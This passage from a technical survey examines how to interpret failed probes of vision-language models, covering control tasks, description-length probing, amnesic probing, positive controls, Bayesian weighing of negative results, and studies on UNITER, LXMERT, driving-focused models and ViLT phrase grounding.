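The choice of probe family determines what a failure can show about the model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) states that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information either. This is reasonable for the last layer of a language model, which is followed only by a small component that turns the state into a predicted word. It is wrong for middle layers, because the attention heads of later layers compute inner products between token states and can therefore match a phrase with a region even where every additive probe is at chance. To support a claim about what the model can use, a probe has to be at least as powerful as the layers after the states it reads.

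### Rival explanations of a failure

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves. Under these standards, a negative result can support only the verdict "not established". The information might lie in a different subspace, in a nonlinear encoding or in components nobody tested. This is a sound default, but a researcher can often learn more by testing the alternatives one at a time. The table lists the main ones for phrase grounding.

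| Possible cause of the low score | Test |
|---|---|
| The model discarded the information | Train the same kind of probe before and after the suspected step, such as a compressor |
| The probe cannot read the form in which the states hold it | Train probes with other formulas on the same states |
| The information is at another layer or token | Probe all layers, and the tokens of the image, the phrase and the answer |
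| The probe had too few examples or trained badly | Plot the score against the number of examples and repeat with several random seeds |
| The labels or the measure do not suit the representation | Predict a simpler label, or score the same predictions with another measure |
| The inputs differ from those the model was trained on | Check the model's own answers on these inputs and repeat the test in its usual format |

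Most readers of a failed probe assume that the model discarded the information, but this is usually the hardest explanation to establish. It is easy to establish if a researcher changes "left" to "right" in the phrase and the states stay exactly the same, because they then contain nothing about the change. Otherwise, the best evidence is a probe that succeeds before a certain step and fails after it, though the step may only have put the information in a form that is harder to read. Training a larger network to reconstruct the earlier states from the later ones can help distinguish these two possibilities. If the original probe succeeds on the reconstructed states, the step did not discard the information.

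The earlier experiments with coloured shapes and with two identical cars strongly support the explanations that a low score comes from the probe's formula or the choice of layer.

It is easy to underestimate how much data a probing study needs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how many examples a study needs to detect a real difference between two probing set-ups. They aimed for a statistical power of 0.8, meaning that the study would find the difference 80% of the time. In one task, which was to tell whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, a probe on BERT did better than one on averaged GloVe vectors, but 1,024 test sentences were not enough to establish this, while 4,096 were. When they added a little random noise to the representations, the number of sentences needed depended heavily on how much noise they added. With noise of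 variance 0.1 added to GloVe, 1,024 test sentences were enough, but with variance 0.03, it took as many as 16,384.

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a formula for the size of the training set, but it is less trustworthy than their experiments. For a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers, they calculated that about 40,000 examples keep the error in accuracy below 5 percentage points. The formula uses the number of possible probes, which they counted by multiplying the 2<sup>32</sup> values that one weight can take by the number of weights. But the weights vary independently, so the correct count is 2<sup>32</sup> raised to the power of the number of weights. With that count, the formula gives about 73 million examples, far more than probes need in practice.

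A rough calculation is often enough to judge a failed grounding probe. Suppose a baseline that ignores the phrase is right for 35% of phrases, and the test set has 1,000 phrases. The 95% margin of error for a probe near that level is about 3 percentage points, so a probe whose true accuracy was 37% would look like a failure in most tests. With 10,000 phrases, the margin shrinks to about 0.9 points, and the same probe could usually be distinguished from the baseline.

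A probe's scores on its training examples help show whether the problem is too little data. A probe that does well on those examples but badly on new ones has memorised its training set, and more data may help. If it does badly on both, more data of the same kind probably won't help, and the cause is more likely to be the probe's formula, its optimisation or the model's states.

A probe can also score low because of the labels or the measure, even when it has found relevant information. It may centre its box on the correct dog but draw it too small to reach the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. The model may also store something close to the label but not identical to it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes trained to detect whether a sentence is true. They did poorly on negated sentences, probably because they had learned a feature that correlated with truth in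 the training data rather than truth itself. A vision-language model could similarly represent the most prominent dog, or the one nearest the left edge, instead of the dog the phrase refers to. A probe for the referent would then do well on some images and fail on others.

How researchers present the inputs can change a score even with the same model and kind of probe. BERT learned by predicting masked words, but most researchers probe it on sentences without masks. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for detailed parts of speech in both conditions, and it was right for 89.5% of unmasked words and 78.3% of masked ones. The probe's training data matter too. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language proficiency tended to rely on the language and topic of a text. Such a probe can fail on a new collection of texts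 even if the model represents proficiency there.

### Controls for success

Most controls researchers developed since 2019 address the opposite problem, a probe that scores well for the wrong reason. The best known is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar could not help a probe predict these labels, so the probe had to memorise the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

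A linear probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates BERT, was right for 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This second probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

A good control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into the model recovers the answer. Copying states from early in the chain recovers it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis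 scored higher than this control. For phrase grounding, a researcher could shuffle the labels among regions of similar size and position.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that control tasks penalise memorising words, which is a normal part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that representations cannot help a probe predict the random labels in these tasks. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the other experiments suggested the opposite.

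Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of *t*<sub>1</sub> labels at log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

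*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*(block *i* + 1),

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the labels in the next one. A probe that learns quickly produces a short code.

Description length can correct a misleading accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, where each word has the same vector in every sentence, a large probe reached 93.7% accuracy on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors were better suited to the random labels, but the description length was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels eight times, but description length was never shorter for them.

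Many researchers also compare a trained model with an untrained one, and the gap in accuracy can be small. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, accuracy on part-of-speech tagging fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

None of these controls reveals whether the model uses what the probe found. For that, Elazar and colleagues removed the information and observed what happened to the model's predictions. If a linear probe reads a property along the direction *w*, the projection

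*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

removes that direction from the state *h*. They trained a new probe on the result, removed its directions as well, and continued until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. As a comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly in this test, in which the words were not masked. Removing detailed part-of-speech information reduced this to 12.3%, while removing random directions reduced it to 56.5%. A probe could detect where a phrase begins with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for the most common answer. But removing that information slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2%, so the last layer contained the information without needing it to predict words.

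Barez and colleagues warn that if predictions stay the same after information is removed, this does not prove that the model does not use it, because the model may have a second copy or another route to the same answer. Removal can also take out more than the intended information. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about grammatical relations, they gave the correct relations back to the model and retrained its output component. Accuracy returned to only 73.8%, so the procedure had evidently removed other information too.

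### Positive controls

These methods do little to explain why a probe failed. Selectivity subtracts a control score from the real score, and if the real score is already at its baseline, the difference adds no information. A removal test needs a direction to remove, and a failed probe doesn't provide one. Description length depends on the family of probes, just as accuracy does. For 1,000 phrases with five equally likely regions each, a code that ignores the states takes 2,322 bits. The code stays near that length, however many examples the probe gets, both for an additive probe on region states that don't depend on the phrase and for an excellent probe on states that contain no information about the link. The learning curve behind the code is more helpful, since a loss that is still falling at the last block suggests that the probe needs more data.

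Control tasks can occasionally change the interpretation of a result that looks like a failure. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network on top of the same word vectors. With a one-hidden-layer probe, selectivity was 8.8 points on the trained layer and 1.6 on the untrained network, although the accuracies of 97.0% and 97.1% might by themselves suggest that ELMo's training had added nothing. Probes on the untrained network probably relied on recognising individual words, which was harder on ELMo's second layer. Both probes scored very high, though, and selectivity would not have helped if they had been at chance.

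A failed probe calls for a positive control, which tests whether the same procedure finds information that is known to be present. Medical laboratories do this routinely by running a sample known to contain a virus alongside patients' samples. Positive controls are less established in probing. Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies, including control tasks, simple probes, causal tests and repeated runs, but not positive controls. Their advice to keep probes as simple as possible lowers the risk of a false success but raises the risk of missing information that is there. Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend always using the probe that performs best.

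Belinkov calls a high reference score a skyline. The score may come from joint training, human annotators, or the best published system. Joint training shows that a model can learn the labels, but it changes the model's states, so it doesn't show that the probe would have found the referent in the original frozen states. For a positive control, a researcher can freeze the jointly trained model and train a new probe on its states, with the same formula and number of examples. If this probe also fails, the original failure is weak evidence about the original model.

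Even this control can be too easy if the joint training used an output layer with the same formula as the probe, because the training will have arranged the states to suit that formula. A fairer control would train the model to give its answer in another form, such as coordinates written as text, and then apply the probe.

An option that takes less work is to add a small fixed vector to the state of the correct region and weaken it until the probe no longer finds it. A linear probe will pass this test easily. To test for matching, the researcher can instead add one code to the phrase state and another to each region state, so that only their product identifies the referent. An additive probe will fail this version however strong the signal is, so the researcher can find the flaw in the probe's formula before attributing a low score to the model.

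Models that can output bounding boxes provide another kind of positive control. If such a model draws the correct box around "the dog on the left" more often than it could without the phrase, information linking the phrase to the region must pass through its hidden states. If a search across all layers and tokens finds nothing, the probing method has failed.

### Weighing a failure with Bayes' rule

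Positive controls matter because the evidence from a failed probe depends on how often the probe would have succeeded if the information had been there. Let *d* be this detection rate, and let *e* be the false-positive rate, the chance that the probe seems to succeed when the model does not encode the link. If the probability that the model encodes the link was *P* before the test, the probability after a failure is

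*P*(1 − *d*) / [*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)(1 − *e*)].

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1. If the probe detects the link 60% of the time, the probability after a failure is 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.31. If it detects the link 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.10. The table also covers other detection rates and a second starting point. All the numbers are illustrative, not measured.

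| Detection rate | Probability after a failure, starting from 0.5 | Probability after a failure, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

At a detection rate of 10%, the probe succeeds equally often whether or not the link exists, so a failure doesn't change the probability that it exists. An additive probe does no better than this when the region states don't depend on the phrase. A success is informative even with a mediocre probe. It raises a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.86 at a detection rate of 60%, and to 0.90 at a rate of 90%.

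The starting probability depends on what "encodes" means. If it means only that the states contain the information in some form, then by the information argument the probability is close to 1 for a model that keeps nearly all of its input, and no realistic probe failure will lower it much. If it means that a linear probe could read the referent from a single state, 0.5 may be reasonable, and a well-tested linear probe can settle the question.

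*Representation in large language models* gives negative results more weight, holding that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. Bayes' rule supports this view if the probes fail for unrelated reasons. If two independent probes that each detect the link 60% of the time both fail, the probability that the link is present falls from 0.5 to 0.16. If five fail, it falls below 0.02. But ten additive probes on ten different layers share the same weakness and may all miss the same match. A series of failures is strong evidence only if the probes differ in their formulas as well as in the layers and tokens they read, and at least some have passed a positive control.

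## Probes on models left as pretraining made them

The simplest design is to probe a pretrained vision-language model without training it further. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) did this with two early models, UNITER and LXMERT. The probes barely beat chance at telling whether a phrase and a region belonged together. Other evidence about UNITER makes it hard to believe that this result reflects a failure of the models.

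### Detecting a link and naming its type

The captions and labelled boxes came from Flickr30k Entities. An image in that dataset has only five or six labelled regions, while the two models usually receive 36, so Cao and colleagues added regions from an object detector. They set two tasks. In the detection task, the probe had to decide whether a phrase referred to a region. In the type task, the probe received only matching phrases and regions, and had to classify each link into one of eight categories, such as people, clothing or animals.

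They trained two kinds of probe on each task. The first was an attention sum over all 144 heads:

*s* = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*w<sub>k</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) + *μ<sub>k</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>*(*j*, *i*)).

Here *a<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) is head *k*'s attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* and *μ<sub>k</sub>* are learned coefficients. The paper prints *a<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) in both terms, which would make one coefficient redundant, so the second term presumably should use *a<sub>k</sub>*(*j*, *i*).

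The other was a pair probe, trained separately on each layer:

*s* = *w* · (*At* ⊙ *Bv*).

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, *t* is the average state of the phrase's tokens, and *v* is the state of the region. With 768 numbers per state, *A*, *B* and *w* hold about 1.2 million weights. This probe multiplies phrase by region, so it can capture interactions between them that an additive probe cannot.

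The table gives accuracy in percent. The untrained networks have the same architecture but random weights.

| Input to the probe | Detection, UNITER | Detection, LXMERT | Type, UNITER | Type, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Attention, untrained network | 50.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 |
| Attention, pretrained model | 52.0 | 53.7 | 75.1 | 54.5 |
| Hidden states, worst layer | 56.9 | 52.6 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
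| Hidden states, best layer | 59.1 | 53.7 | 94.3 | 93.4 |

Cao and colleagues concluded from the detection scores that no single attention pattern or feature covers all the links, and they called the type scores encouraging. They suggested that the two sets of scores differ because attention behaves differently for different types of link. The type task benefits from these differences, while the detection task mixes all the types together. This might explain the attention probe's results, but it explains the pair probe's results less well, since that probe reads hidden states.

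A simpler explanation for the high type scores is that the probe can get the type from the phrase alone. Cao and colleagues warned in a footnote that the text could leak information about the link, and gave the example "A guard with a white hat". The problem is more serious than a footnote suggests, because the type is a category of the thing the phrase names, so "a guard" means "people" whatever the region shows. Every pair in this task is a true link, so the probe never has to judge whether a phrase and a region match. The scores also hardly change from the first layer to the last, as one would expect if the probe mainly read the noun.

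Random guessing is also too low a baseline for this task. An untrained network's attention was enough to score 58% and 66%, perhaps because some types are much more common than others. LXMERT's attention scored lower with pretraining than without it. A probe given only the phrase would have been a better baseline, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Does UNITER link phrases to regions?

Only the detection task tests phrase grounding, and its low scores could suggest that pretraining does not teach these models to link words with regions. *Weak Supervision helps Emergence of Word-Object Alignment and improves Vision-Language Tasks* (2019) had already argued that such links don't arise from training on tasks alone, and proposed an extra loss to encourage them.

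UNITER's developers included a loss of this kind. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *UNITER*, treated the words of a caption and the regions of its image as two piles of equal total weight, and computed the cheapest way to move one pile onto the other:

loss = min<sub>*T*</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *T<sub>ij</sub>* (1 − cos(*w<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>j</sub>*)).

*T<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight moved from word *i* to region *j*, and moving weight adds little to the loss when the two states point in similar directions. If the state of "dog" resembles only the dog's region, the plan that minimizes the loss sends the word's weight there. The loss uses no labels for which word goes with which region, and by itself it doesn't force the model to tell regions apart, because it would be just as low if every word resembled every region equally.

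Cao and colleagues did not list the losses used to train the copy of UNITER they probed, so it may have been trained without this one. That probably matters little. After fine-tuning on RefCOCO+, the smaller of Chen and colleagues' two models reached 74.8% accuracy when pretrained with the loss and 74.5% without it.

For fine-tuning, they added a small network on top of the region states and trained the whole model for five epochs to pick the region a phrase describes. Given boxes drawn by people, the final version of the smaller model picked the right one for 91.6% of phrases on the RefCOCO validation set, 83.7% on RefCOCO+ and 86.5% on RefCOCOg. These scores are somewhat inflated because the detector that supplied the region vectors had seen some of the test images in training.

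Much of the performance also comes from fine-tuning. The same network reached 68.7% on RefCOCO+ when fine-tuned without pretraining. Pretraining on images and captions added about six points, so fine-tuning could teach most of the skill from labelled phrases and the detector's vectors.

A comparison with the text-only models studied by Ilharco and colleagues gives a stronger reason to doubt the detection result. Their pair probe learned to match BERT's states for nouns with a detector's vectors for the right kinds of object. UNITER's first layer also holds states computed from words and detector vectors, and the type task confirms that a probe can recover the noun from the phrase. A pair probe should therefore be able to learn which words go with which appearances, even if UNITER had never linked them. In Flickr30k Entities, matching the kind of object is often enough to find the region.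 The 56.9% accuracy on this layer therefore suggests a problem with the test itself.

Other results in the same paper also suggest that UNITER connects words with regions. Cao and colleagues used the same kind of pair probe to decide whether two regions were related, such as a person and the hat they are wearing. The images came from Visual Genome, which has short captions for parts of images. The probe was right 77.0% of the time on the detector's raw vectors and 86.4% on UNITER's tenth layer. When they replaced the caption with an unrelated one, accuracy on that layer fell to 74.2%. A matching caption evidently adds information to the region states that helps the probe tell which regions are related. This would be surprising if the model never connected words with regions, although the probe may have picked up some hints from the words alone. The result also serves as a rough positive control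 for this kind of probe.

Some attention heads gave more weight to the correct links without any probe. In one head of UNITER's ninth layer, the average attention weight from an animal region was 0.285 to the phrase describing it and 0.139 to a random phrase. For each type of link, Cao and colleagues also counted how often the head they had selected gave the correct pair more weight than any other pair. It did so 59% of the time for instruments, 53% for animals and 33% for people. They did not report the chance level, which depends on the number of other pairs.

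The labels may explain part of the low detection score. If the unlinked examples included the extra regions from the detector, some of those regions probably covered almost the same area as a labelled box, so the probe would have had to accept one box around the dog and reject another. Photographs with several people pose a similar difficulty, because a region showing one man looks much like one showing another. Without a positive control on the fine-tuned UNITER, the 59% score is only weak evidence against grounding in the frozen model.

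### The caption's grammar in the region states

Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022), in *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, found a better-controlled negative result. They probed UNITER and ViLBERT, a model with separate streams for words and regions, for what they called a scene tree. This tree arranges the regions of an image in the way that the grammar of the caption arranges the phrases. For "a man in a hat", the region of the hat hangs below the region of the man. Their probes learned a matrix *B* that maps each region state *h* to 128 numbers, and predicted

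distance(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*)‖² and depth(*i*) = ‖*Bh<sub>i</sub>*‖².

Distance is the number of steps between two regions in the tree, and a region's depth is its number of steps from the top. The depth probe did slightly better on UNITER and ViLBERT than on the detector's raw vectors. The distance probe did worse on the two models than on the raw vectors, and its scores fell sharply from the early layers to the late ones. The probe could extract distances from the raw vectors, so neither its formula nor the labels can explain the whole decline. The models' layers made distances harder for the probe to extract.

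However, the result has limited bearing on phrase grounding. The same picture can have different trees depending on its caption. The dog is below the man in the tree for "a man walking a dog" but above him in the tree for "a dog walked by a man". A model could link both phrases to the right regions without storing either tree in the region states. The raw vectors also scored well although the detector had no access to the caption, so the probe must have relied partly on regularities such as hats usually being below people in the trees. Milewski and colleagues attributed the decline to the pretraining losses, which in their view require only basic features of each region.

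Region states may also draw less on the text than word states draw on the image. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) tested this by removing parts of the input. In one version, the researchers removed only the regions that matched a phrase and had the model predict hidden words in that phrase. Milewski and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that models use images much more when predicting text than they use text when predicting image content.

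### Positions that LXMERT encodes but does not match with words

A probe can also succeed where the model fails. To understand "the dog on the left", a model needs the dogs' positions and must connect them with the word "left". *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models* (Rösch and Libovický, 2023) tested these two requirements separately on LXMERT.

For the first test, they froze the model and trained a small nonlinear probe on nine relations between regions, such as whether one region's centre is further left than another's. For the second, they used LXMERT's own output for whether a caption matches an image. They took correct captions and replaced a position word with its opposite, so a screen "in the background" became a screen "in the foreground". The model should reject all of the altered captions.

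They also pretrained versions of LXMERT without the regions' coordinates, and versions with two added tasks. One was to predict the nine relations, and the other was to reject captions with swapped position words. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Probe: which region is further left | Probe: all nine relations | Random captions rejected | Swapped captions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordinates | 65.0 | 80.0 | 97.4 | 1.4 |
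| With coordinates | 94.3 | 88.7 | 96.8 | 1.7 |
| No coordinates, added tasks | 88.1 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 78.1 |
| With coordinates, added tasks | 98.8 | 92.1 | 97.7 | 79.3 |

The second row shows the difference between encoding information and using it. A probe could tell which region was further left 94.3% of the time, but the model accepted almost every caption with the wrong position word. Its pretraining explains this failure. The developers created mismatched examples by pairing images with random captions, and a model can reject most of those captions by checking which objects they mention. Also, only 2.9% of the captions from COCO, one of the two main sources, contained a position word such as "left" or "right".

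The average over all nine relations understates the value of the coordinates. Even without them, the probe reached 80.0% accuracy, because the kind of object often reveals its position, as with sky, which is usually at the top, and shoes, which are usually at the bottom. Left and right are harder to guess this way, and the coordinates raised accuracy on that relation by 29 points.

The added tasks raised the rejection of swapped captions to 79.3%, which Rösch and Libovický took as a sign that the model now connected positions with words. The model without coordinates (third row) did almost as well, at 78.1%, which casts some doubt on this. It may have inferred positions from the appearance of the regions, but it may also have learned which captions sound unnatural, such as one that puts the sky below the trees. The test also included only wrong captions, so it doesn't show how many correct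 ones the model now rejects. The added tasks brought no improvement on GQA, a set of questions about images. The model with coordinates answered 58.7% correctly, compared with 59.0% before.

Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022), in *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, found a similar weakness in several models of this period. The models combined text and image successfully for colour, but seemed to rely on biases in the text for object position and size.

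### Missing or unused information in current models

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer models answer wrongly because information is missing, which they call perceptual failure, or because the models don't use it, which they call cognitive failure. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's two blinkers was on, or whether a pedestrian or a bicycle was moving left or right. They used six models with fewer than four billion parameters. Two were versions of VST, which its developers had trained for spatial reasoning, and one, DriveFusionQA, was specialised for driving.

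For each concept and distance, they trained linear probes on 400 images per class and tested them on 50 per class. To compare a probe with the model's answer, they used the last token's state after the final layer. A linear probe suits this state because the model applies only a linear map to it. The table shows percent accuracy at a distance of 5 metres, where chance is 50%.

| Model | Blinker: answer | Blinker: probe | Bicycle direction: answer | Bicycle direction: probe | Pedestrian direction: answer | Pedestrian direction: probe |
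|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 64.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100.0 | 99.9 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| VST, supervised training only | 58.0 | 98.1 | 49.0 | 85.5 | 50.0 | 62.6 |
| VST, with reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 99.7 | 38.0 | 87.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50.0 | 89.2 | 50.0 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 66.6 |

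InternVL3.5 is the clearest case of unused information. Its last state almost perfectly separated the left blinker from the right one, but its answers were no better than guessing. For the pedestrian's direction, both the probes and the answers had low accuracy. With only 100 test images, a probe score near 60% is hard to distinguish from chance.

The answers in the table came from prompts that listed the possible answers and required a one-word reply. When Theodoridis and colleagues instead asked the question directly and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", Qwen3-VL fell from 100% to 52% on the blinkers and Ovis2.5 from 100% to 50%. A gap between probe results and the model's answers may therefore reflect the wording of the question as much as a fixed inability of the model.

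Part of the gap may also arise when the model selects an output word. The vocabulary contains many near-synonyms and spelling variants of each answer, which can draw probability away from the expected word. Theodoridis and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' scores for about 150,000 tokens and forced it to rely on only a few of them. In some cases it nearly closed the gap by using variants of the right answer, but in others it found nothing useful.

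Low probe scores in this study again depended on the input the probe was given. When the researchers averaged all the image tokens in the last layer of the image encoder, probes for the blinker scored between 53% and 58%. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the best probes on the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL reached about 92% and 86%. The encoders had preserved the light's position, but averaging all the tokens together had discarded it. In the middle layers of the language models, probes could recover the answer without separate averages for left and right.

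By contrast, probes on the separate halves in Ovis2.5 could read the pedestrian's direction fairly well from the image encoder at short distances, but probes on the language model could not. Calling this a "perceptual failure" is misleading, because the image encoder had captured the direction but the language model did not carry it to the last token in a form the probes could read.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether the models use what the probes found by adding each probe's direction to the hidden states and checking whether the model's description of the image changed. In InternVL3.5, this switched the blinker in 26 of 31 descriptions and left the rest of each description accurate. So the direction can influence what the model writes, even though the model answered the blinker question at chance. The success rates are somewhat generous because the researchers tried five strengths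 per image and counted a success if any worked.

This test can also miss information that a model uses. In DriveFusionQA, adding the direction for "two pedestrians" changed only 3 of 38 descriptions, and Theodoridis and colleagues suggested that specialised training might have weakened this information's effect on the output. But the same model correctly answered 83.4% of questions about the number of pedestrians, compared with 20% for guessing. It must therefore use some information about their number, so the test may have changed the wrong direction or the wrong layer.

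## Probing models trained on tasks that seem to need grounding

Pretraining on photographs and captions gives a model little reason to work out which of two dogs a phrase refers to, but training on a task that depends on such distinctions might. In *A Joint Study of Phrase Grounding and Task Performance*, Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and Artzi (2023) trained models on three such tasks and tested whether they could also ground the phrases in the texts. The models did fairly well on the tasks but grounded phrases poorly, and a linear probe on their activations recovered only part of the missing grounding. Kojima and colleagues concluded that the activations "can only ground phrases to a limited extent". They blamed the learning process rather than the architecture, because the same models grounded phrases much better after training on region labels. Their conclusion about the architecture is better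 supported than their conclusion about the activations.

### Three tasks with labelled phrases

The first task uses Touchdown, a collection of New York street panoramas paired with texts. Each text describes where to find a teddy bear, for example on the top panel of a green dumpster, between the two handles. The bear does not appear in the picture, so a model has to work out the spot from the objects around it. An answer is correct if it lies within 40 pixels of the true spot, in a panorama 3,712 pixels wide. Kojima and colleagues paid crowd workers to draw 167,979 boxes for 145,839 phrases in these texts. The phrases refer to objects and to areas such as "the top of the door", and some are pronouns.

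The second task uses KiloGram, a dataset of about a thousand tangrams, which are figures made of seven flat pieces. In *Abstract Visual Reasoning with Tangram Shapes*, Ji, Kojima and colleagues (2022) collected descriptions of what each figure looks like and which pieces form its parts. From these, Kojima and colleagues generated boxes for the parts and sentences such as one about a llama with a body, legs, a head and a neck. The model plays what psychologists call a reference game, in which it receives one sentence and ten figures and has to choose the figure the sentence describes. Ji and colleagues found that descriptions of parts helped both people and models, so the game seems a good place to look for phrase grounding.

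The third task is a reference game with six photographs from Flickr30k Entities. One photograph belongs to the caption, and the other five are those that CLIP rates as most similar to it. The usual test on this dataset, which Plummer, Wang and colleagues (2015) defined in *Flickr30k Entities*, is easier because the model receives a single image and a caption that accurately describes it.

For both games, Kojima and colleagues joined the candidates into one large picture, so that a model could solve all three tasks by pointing to a location. The model also has to ground the phrases in this joined picture. If the caption mentions "a dog" and three of the six photographs contain one, only the dog in the photograph that the caption describes counts as correct.

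### A decoder on top of ViLT

ViLT cannot output locations, so Kojima and colleagues added a decoder called Aligner. ViLT first processes the whole text together with the image. The decoder receives a query vector *q*, which is the average of the final states of the phrase's tokens, and attaches a copy of *q* to the final state of every image patch. Several deconvolution layers, which enlarge a grid of vectors, turn the result into a map with one score per pixel, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. To get a region from this map, the researchers divided it by its highest value and kept the pixels above a threshold, chosen to maximize mean IoU on validation data.

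The same decoder solves the tasks when given a different query. In Touchdown, the query is the word "touchdown" or "bear", and in the games it is the entire text. The answer is the pixel with the highest probability.

All versions of the model start from the public ViLT weights, which come from training on images and captions. Some versions then go through grounding pretraining on 1.3 million pairs of images and texts with labelled phrases. After that, every version trains on one of the tasks, either alone or together with the region labels for that benchmark. In this joint training, the task and the region labels have equal weight:

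loss = 0.5 *L*<sub>task</sub> + 0.5 *L*<sub>grounding</sub>.

Both terms measure how far the predicted map *Ŝ* is from a correct map *S*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *S*(*x*) log(*S*(*x*) / *Ŝ*(*x*)) over all pixels *x*. For a phrase, the correct map spreads the probability evenly over the labelled boxes. For a task, it is a bell-shaped peak around the correct point.

Kojima and colleagues also tested MDETR (Kamath, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a detector that takes text as input and draws boxes around the things the text mentions.

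The next table shows ViLT's task accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the correlation between task performance and phrase grounding. To calculate the correlation, the researchers averaged the IoU over all phrases in each example and compared this average with the example's task result. The Flickr30k figures come from the test set and the others from the development sets.

| Training | Flickr30k | Touchdown | KiloGram |
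|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.6 (0.04) | 51.7 (0.04) | 20.9 (0.00) |
| Task and region labels | 58.5 (0.81) | 54.5 (0.47) | 23.8 (0.84) |
| Grounding pretraining, then task only | 63.4 (0.02) | 59.2 (0.43) | 29.0 (0.00) |
| Grounding pretraining, then task and region labels | 65.9 (0.85) | 61.5 (0.50) | 62.6 (0.87) |

Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time on Flickr30k and 10% on KiloGram. On Touchdown, the best earlier model had reached 24.8%. People are right in 94% of a sample of 100 Flickr30k games. They are right in 63% of the KiloGram games, about as often as ViLT with both kinds of region labels.

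The Flickr30k game probably does not require phrase grounding. CLIP reaches 61.3% without training on the game, even though the researchers used CLIP to select the distractors. It normally scores a caption against a photograph by comparing one vector for each, with no step that assigns phrases to regions.

### What the probe recovered

A model that cannot show the right region may still represent it internally. To test this, Kojima and colleagues froze the versions of ViLT and its decoder that they had trained on the task alone. They took the decoder's grid of vectors after each deconvolution layer, enlarged all the grids to the size of the last one, and joined the vectors at each location into one long vector *f*(*x*). The probe multiplies this vector by a single set of weights *w*, the same at every location, and predicts

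*p*(*x*) = exp(*w* · *f*(*x*)) / Σ<sub>*x*′</sub> exp(*w* · *f*(*x*′)).

They trained *w* on the region labels of each benchmark. The table compares the mean IoU of the model's own output, the probe and joint training. The last column shows the share of the gap between the model's own output and joint training that the probe closes. For Flickr30k with grounding pretraining, this is (20.32 − 4.70) / (40.98 − 4.70), or 43%.

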